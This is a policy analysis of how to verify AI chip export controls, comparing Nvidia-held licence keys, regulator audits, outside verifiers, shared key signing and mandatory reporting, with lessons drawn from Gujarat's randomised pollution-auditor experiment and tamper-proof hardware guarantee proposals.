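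A real control would strengthen Beijing's argument. If a US-approved party held the licence key for chips in Chinese data centres, Chinese officials could truthfully say that a foreign government might be able to stop the chips from working. Nvidia would find it hard to reassure them. It could offer to show them the firmware and design files, but it might need Washington's permission, because US export controls also cover the technology behind advanced chips.

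How much Nvidia would lose depends on whether Beijing would have excluded its chips anyway. China wants its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and the Financial Times reported that officials discouraged purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D after concluding that Chinese chips had become comparable, so security may have been partly a pretext. Nvidia also has little business left to lose in China in the short run. It may lose more in the Gulf or Europe if buyers there conclude that Beijing was right about who controls the chips.

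Nvidia has already faced incompatible demands from the US and Chinese governments. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. Two years later, US export controls began barring Nvidia from selling them its best chips. In September 2025, China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions of the approval and the country's competition law. The regulator did not say which conditions Nvidia had violated.

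The licence key would make the conflict worse. Suppose a Chinese company legally rents half of the 10,000-chip cluster in Malaysia, and Washington then orders Nvidia to let the chips' licences lapse. If Nvidia obeys, the tenant could sue it in China, where a 2021 law lets Chinese companies seek damages from anyone who carries out foreign measures that count as discriminatory under the law. If Nvidia keeps renewing the licences, it risks penalties at home. Without the key, Nvidia could tell both governments that it had no way to stop the chips.

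Nvidia can only partly give that answer now, because it holds the firmware key. But a firmware update requires the key holder to act, while a licence restricts the chip's owner if the key holder doesn't renew it, so a government could present its demand as a request to delay renewal.

### Spies and the people who hold keys

If a foreign government can't get what it wants from a chipmaker through pressure, its intelligence service might try to get it secretly. Nvidia's board has set up a committee of independent directors, with its own lawyers, to investigate press reports that a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang. The company's announcement refers to those reports and not to a finding of its own. The board has promised to finish the investigation, and Huang has agreed to cooperate.

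Jensen Huang has denied giving confidential information to Alice Huang, who is at the centre of the reports. He told senators that he had not believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that the US government had never given him a defensive briefing, a warning that officials can give to people whom foreign services may be targeting. Trump has said that he does not know that she is a spy. He also said that, according to the attorney general, the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump still urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls.

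Huang testified that, on his lawyers' advice, he had not reported the relationship to the government in connection with his security clearance. When Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked whether he still used the phone and laptop that Alice Huang had had access to, he said he had returned his old devices to the company and would like to cooperate with a forensic examination. Neither answer establishes that anyone obtained secrets.

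Someone who could read a chief executive's laptop might learn which customers Nvidia suspected, when its inspectors would visit, or which engineers could approve a signature, even though the laptop would not normally hold a signing key. A chipmaker that issued licences would have more of this information, and others would try harder to steal it. Dividing control of the key among several people would protect against one compromised executive, but it would do little to protect plans that everyone on the compliance team can read. Nvidia's chief security officer now reports directly to Huang, so warnings should reach the top faster, except when they concern Huang himself.

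### Would a regulator be easier to pressure?

Giving the licence key to a regulator would remove the chipmaker's conflict between sales and enforcement, but it would put the key under a government's direct control. If BIS held it, the president could order the agency to stop signing licences for a particular country and could replace officials who objected. Nvidia could at least refuse, go to court, warn its investors or take its case to the public, as Apple did in 2016.

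Recent events give this objection some support. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the November rule under its own name, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The White House has good reason to coordinate policy on China, but an agency that issues rules written elsewhere would probably also sign or refuse licences when told to. Courts offer limited protection because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

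Governments also bargain with export approvals. In July 2025, Lutnick said that the administration had made H20 sales part of its negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets. If BIS controlled chip licences, American negotiators could offer to renew them, or threaten to let them lapse, in a dispute unrelated to chips, such as one over tariffs, and a hospital in Kuala Lumpur could lose its computing power as a result.

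But Nvidia's independence is worth less than this comparison implies. The president could use export rules, which BIS can put into force in a day, to order Nvidia to refuse licences. The company has accepted a revenue share that isn't based on any published rule, and its board relied on officials' assurances when it reinstated Huang. Unlike BIS, Nvidia is also exposed to pressure from Beijing, because it has Chinese staff and hopes to sell in China again. A foreign customer would therefore be choosing between two key holders: BIS, which Washington controls directly, and Nvidia, which Washington can usually persuade and which has commercial interests of its own.

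A regulator would be more accountable than a chipmaker in some respects, because everyone would know that it held the key and Congress could question its officials about a refusal. A chipmaker could blame a delayed licence on a technical fault, and the customer might never learn that a government had asked for the delay.

The objection is much weaker against letting a regulator check chips. BIS can already demand sales records and audit licence holders, so reading the chips' reports directly would give it more information but no new way to stop anyone's work. With a licence key, it could shut down a foreign data centre that had broken no rule, and the owner would have at most 30 days to find a US official willing to hear its case.

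## Which arrangements would use the chipmaker's access without relying on its judgement?

Anyone who checks AI chips needs the chipmaker's certificates, firmware records and sales data, but someone other than the chipmaker can decide whether a customer's explanation of a suspicious result is good enough. For export controls, the most promising arrangement is a law that requires the chipmaker to report suspicious results promptly, combined with audits by people whom neither the chipmaker nor its customer has chosen. This doesn't require a licence key, but it does require a government agency with the staff and independence to act on the reports.

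Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia runs 10,000 Blackwell chips and has ordered another 20,000 for about $1 billion. Then 400 of its chips stop sending their daily attestations. The neocloud says it put them in storage after a cooling fault, but it actually sold them to a buyer in China. The table shows what would happen under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who judges the excuse | When BIS would hear | What happens to the 400 chips |
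|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia checks and licenses alone | Nvidia | When Nvidia chooses to tell it | Stop within 30 days if Nvidia refuses renewal |
| Nvidia checks, BIS audits | Nvidia, then BIS | At the next audit | Keep running |
| Nvidia vouches, an outsider checks | The outsider | Next day, if the outsider is BIS or must inform it | Keep running |
| Three parties share licence signing | Any two of the three | When the chips come up for renewal | Stop within 30 days if two parties refuse |
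| Nvidia must report, assigned auditors investigate | The auditor, then BIS | Within a legal deadline | Keep running |

Where the chips keep running, BIS can still investigate the neocloud and block its next shipment.

### Nvidia decides alone

Nvidia would notice the gap the next morning and could search its repair records for a cooling fault, so it is better placed than anyone else to test the neocloud's explanation. But it would lose about $700 million in gross profit if it cancelled the new order. An account manager could accept the excuse in one phone call, and nobody outside the company would know. If Nvidia also signed the licences, a government that wanted the neocloud stopped, or left alone, would have to persuade only one company.

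The seller's own inspections might not prevent smuggling. GeoComply and the American Security Fund's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers reportedly installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited for server equipment developers to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China.

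### BIS audits Nvidia's checks

With audits, Nvidia would still judge the excuse first, but its staff would know that BIS might later ask why they had accepted it. Nvidia would have to keep the signed results and a record of every alert it closed, with the reason, so that BIS could review the alerts Nvidia had dismissed as well as those it had passed on.

Audits also come late. If BIS audited each large customer once a year, the audit would come about six months after the 400 chips disappeared, on average. BIS may not be able to audit even that often. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, it has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 checks a year on the use of all the goods it controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) notes that the administration has requested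 $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, but doubts that this would close the gap.

Nvidia would probably accept audits, since it already promotes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to prepare for them. Audits would make a lenient decision harder to hide, but enforcement would depend on how many auditors BIS had and which companies its leaders let them examine.

### An outsider checks the reports

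Nvidia could instead certify the device keys, publish the reference values and let an outside verifier check the attestations, as Intel did with SGX. The neocloud would send them to the verifier, which would see the gap as soon as Nvidia could. The verifier would have no billion-dollar order to protect, but it would need Nvidia's repair records to find out whether the cooling fault was real.

Chandra and colleagues propose a useful division of labour for overseeing AI agents. One part of the verifier establishes facts, another judges what they mean, and the people affected can challenge a finding of harm. For chips, Nvidia's service could report that 400 named chips had passed every check until March 1 and that it had received nothing from them since. The outsider would judge whether that was suspicious, and the neocloud could appeal.

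Something like this already exists in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department approved the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as the third-party security consultant for part of Shaheen III, a supercomputer at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) reports that BIS's export licence conditions determined how the site checks compliance, and that the machine still ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026. The consultancy discloses an interest in the spread of such roles and concedes that the project had unusual advantages, including support from the head of state and individually negotiated licence conditions. The case shows that a chip buyer will accept an outside checker in exchange for an export licence, but not that the checker would report a client that broke the rules.

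Nvidia has little reason to refuse this arrangement, because it already supplies certificates and reference values to outside verifiers. However, it would lose control over how its customers are judged, and might worry that an outside verifier would mistake a legitimate repair for tampering. The arrangement removes Nvidia's conflict of interest, but the verifier could have its own, depending on who hires and pays it.

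### Three parties share the licence key

If Nvidia, BIS and a Malaysian agency shared the licence key, they could test the neocloud's claim that the chips are in storage in a way that no other arrangement allows. Stored chips don't need new licences, but the buyer in China would need them within 30 days to keep using the chips. If the neocloud forwarded the buyer's requests, the key holders would see that chips supposedly in storage were using up their allowances. If it didn't forward them, the chips would stop working.

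This works only if someone compares the licence requests with the missing attestations. A neocloud that prepared better could invent an excuse that kept the chips in use, such as a broken monitoring program. Because renewal needs only two of three signatures, Nvidia and the Malaysian agency could accept the excuse and renew the licences over BIS's objection.

Sharing the key protects against one dishonest or compromised key holder, but not against Nvidia's control of the firmware unless the parties also share the power to sign firmware. Nvidia is also least likely to accept this arrangement, because it would have to build the kind of control it has promised never to build. Every customer would depend on the key holders to keep its chips running, and two of the three would be government agencies. These drawbacks are large compared with the benefit for export controls, which is stopping 400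 chips that BIS could already investigate if it heard about them in time.

### Nvidia must report, and others choose the auditor

Under a duty to report, Nvidia would have to send BIS the serial numbers of the 400 chips, their last attestations and its own delivery and repair records, perhaps within three days. It could include its opinion of the excuse but could not delay the report to form one. An official or independent body would then pick an auditor from an approved list, who would visit the neocloud within a week and ask to see the chips.

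The auditor would know which chips to ask for. An inspector without the report who picked 30 serial numbers at random from the delivery list would have a 29 percent chance of picking none of the missing chips.

The Chip Security Act would create part of this arrangement. The House committee's version requires BIS to be told when a check fails, but the text that the House Rules Committee published in August 2025 placed the duty to report on whoever held an export licence or similar authorisation. That could be a server maker that never sees the chips' attestations, so the duty should fall on whoever receives the attestations. If BIS accepted companies' formal statements about their chips instead of location checks, it would again be relying on the chipmaker's judgement.

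Congress would have to add the auditors, and Avellar writes that BIS has no system for accrediting them. In the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) sees the Act's leaving the main responsibility with companies as an advantage, because they can choose the method that suits them. That is a good reason to let Nvidia choose between timing and inspections, but a poor reason to let it decide which failures matter.

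The law would have to define a suspicious result, and a poor definition could produce too many reports or too few. If one chip in 1,000 stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, a million chips would produce 1,000 reports a month, and the auditors could not follow up most of them. If Nvidia had to report only when 1 percent of a site's chips stopped responding in the same week, the neocloud could remove 99 of its 10,000 chips every week without triggering a report. A rule that also counted losses over a year would catch this.

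Nvidia would probably tolerate the reporting duty better than a licence key, because nobody could use the duty to stop a chip. Nvidia could also tell customers that it had no choice about reporting them. But BIS could ignore a report about a company with connections to the White House. Congress could make that harder by requiring BIS to publish how many reports it received, how many led to visits, and how long each took.

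### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for choosing auditors this way comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could audit a factory for at most three years in a row. Even so, auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements.

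Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for the two years of the experiment. The new system made four changes:

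- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whereas factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

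Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory had not hired them. The false reports under the old system therefore came mostly from its incentives rather than from a few dishonest firms.

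Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system about six months after the last audits. This is a modest fall compared with how widely the readings varied, but the dirtiest factories accounted for most of it. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

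### What carries over to chips

The experiment suggests that accreditation alone would do little. Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private auditors and approve their plans, and that the importer hire one of them. BIS could penalise an auditor for not carrying out its plan. But Gujarat also certified its auditors and threatened to punish them, and factories still bought favourable reports. A neocloud that could choose its auditor would have a reason to prefer one that accepted excuses about storage. BIS could keep most of Grunewald's proposal but assign the auditors itself.

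A levy on chips could pay for the inspections. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would cost $2.5 million a year and give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low if inspectors have to travel abroad. If each inspection cost ten times as much and a second auditor repeated one in five, the total would be $30 million a year, or $30 per chip each year. Grunewald's figures imply that a chip costs about $50,000, so buyers would hardly notice the levy.

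Repeat visits would work well for auditing chips. A second auditor could arrive a few days later and ask to see the chips with the same serial numbers. Two honest pollution readings can differ because pollution changes from day to day, but a chip that was in the rack on Monday should still be there on Thursday, or the neocloud should be able to explain where it went.

The sums at stake are much larger than in Gujarat, though. The 400 missing chips are worth about $20 million, so the neocloud could offer its auditor far more than the fee for a visit. Suppose it offered $1 million, and there was a 20 percent chance that a second auditor would visit and discover the lie. The first auditor would lose money on average by accepting only if being caught cost more than $5 million. A large inspection company could lose that much if it lost its accreditation, but one of its employees might not, so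 individual inspectors would also have to fear prosecution.

Gujarat's regulator also had direct power over the factories and could have their electricity cut off. BIS has no right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, although it can make access a condition of the export licence. Malaysia might prefer its own inspectors, who would be closer to the site but perhaps more reluctant to embarrass a large local employer. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. Far fewer companies could inspect an AI data centre, and some may already work for Nvidia or its customers.

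In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the factories under Gujarat's new system submitted no reports, which was not significantly different from the share among the other factories. Assigned auditors could make chip inspections more honest, but they would not find chips at a company that BIS did not know about. To find those chips, BIS would still need Nvidia's sales records and its distributors' records.

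### Companies that sell location checks

Some companies already offer to do part of the outsider's job. GeoComply, which provides location checks for online gambling and other regulated industries, wants to provide them for AI chips too. It and the American Security Fund propose a system in which "trusted entities" would run landmark servers in friendly countries. The servers would time their signals to one another as well as to the chips, so that nobody could secretly move a server. Each chip would prove its identity with its own device key. Nvidia would still vouch for the chip, while an outsider would measure its location.

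GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* promises companies' export compliance teams that they can set the thresholds for an alert and choose what happens after one. If Nvidia bought the service on those terms, it would be paying the outside checker, much as factories in Gujarat paid their auditors, and also deciding when the checker should send an alert. To avoid relying on Nvidia's judgement, BIS would have to set the thresholds and get the alerts directly.

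Six tracking companies endorsed the Chip Security Act in June 2026, according to a summary in the OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They stand to gain customers from the Act and so have a reason to exaggerate, which makes their support weak evidence that the technology is ready. GeoComply and the American Security Fund write that nobody can forge a chip's signature, but this is true only while the device key stays secret.

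Researchers without a commercial interest have reached a more cautious version of the same view. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET says that a location check should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only timing and physical inspections currently qualify. BIS should let companies use any method that meets all four tests. CSET prefers timing because it found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did in every one of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, though Feldgoise sees serious limitations in it. Avellar also suggests using timing first, but notes that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Inspection by video would be cheaper than a visit, but a neocloud could stage the scene or fake it with AI.

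An outside company could time the chips' replies, and auditors could visit the sites where something looked wrong. Timing would not disprove the neocloud's excuse that its chips were in storage, because a chip in storage cannot reply, but it would help the auditors decide when to visit.

### Can Nvidia's own reforms replace outside checks?

Nvidia wants to fix some of the problem internally, through its new board committee, chief compliance officer and head of global intelligence. Nvidia says the compliance officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. When it announced the reforms on November 30, 2026, the company had not filled that post and was considering outside candidates.

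A compliance chief who can go directly to the board is an improvement. If the neocloud's account manager wanted to accept the storage excuse, the compliance chief could overrule him. If Jensen Huang then sided with the account manager, the compliance chief could take the matter to the board. Someone hired from outside would also have fewer friendships to protect. The head of global intelligence has less protection, because that post reports only to the chief executive.

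But the directors answer to shareholders, who would share the profit from the $1 billion order. Gujarat's rules for auditors were also meant to protect their independence, but the rules failed because the factories still paid the auditors. Nvidia's reforms may work better, since its directors can lose their reputations and its executives can go to prison. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the reforms had worked, because a year with no reported violations could mean either that customers were honest or that nobody had looked hard.

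The reforms would be more valuable alongside a duty to report. The compliance chief could sign each report to BIS and be personally liable for failing to file one, which would give them a strong argument against a sales manager. Nvidia's employees could also have a protected way to tell BIS about an alert that a manager had buried. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes a relatively simple and ready-to-use way to verify international agreements on AI. The programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company.

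### Hardware that every side can inspect

All five arrangements rely on Nvidia's device keys and firmware, which outsiders cannot fully examine. That may be acceptable for American export controls, but it would be a bigger problem for a US-China agreement, because China would be relying on an American company's account of what its chips were doing.

Petrie and colleagues try to solve this with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", which would handle everything going into and out of the chip. The processor's design would be open source, so American, Chinese and independent engineers could check it for hidden functions. It would sign statements about the chip's work and could combine them across a data centre. For example, it could confirm that a company had trained a model with less than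 an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the model or the exact amount.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside, and some versions would also destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This separation addresses part of Nvidia's objection to kill switches, but customers might still worry that a faulty sensor could destroy a $50,000 chip.

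The owner could use the processor only to prove things voluntarily, which would give nobody the power to stop a chip. Alternatively, a group of governments could set rules for the processor to enforce. The processor could then block a chip that broke the rules or missed a firmware update, so Nvidia's objection would apply again. Inspectors can confirm that the code follows the rules, but they cannot stop governments from agreeing on bad ones.

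The finished product also has to match the open design. Petrie and colleagues therefore want every party to the agreement to be able to monitor the supply chain for the enclosures and processors to its own satisfaction. China would have to let American inspectors watch any factory it used, and the United States would have to give Chinese inspectors the same access. Nvidia would still design the AI chip inside the enclosure, but it would have much less opportunity to misreport what the chip did, because the data would have to pass through a processor that others had inspected.

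Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and enforce only simple rules. Existing data centres might get something similar sooner. Baker and colleagues describe devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept data passing between chips to check whether it fits the work the owner has declared. Engineers could add some of these devices to chips already in use, though the strongest versions would need new hardware next to the chip. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around both these devices and the security features inside chips until researchers solve several open problems.

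A guarantee processor would not have shown BIS where the 400 chips went, because the chips would have sent no reports once the neocloud unplugged them. An auditor would still have had to go to Malaysia and ask to see them.
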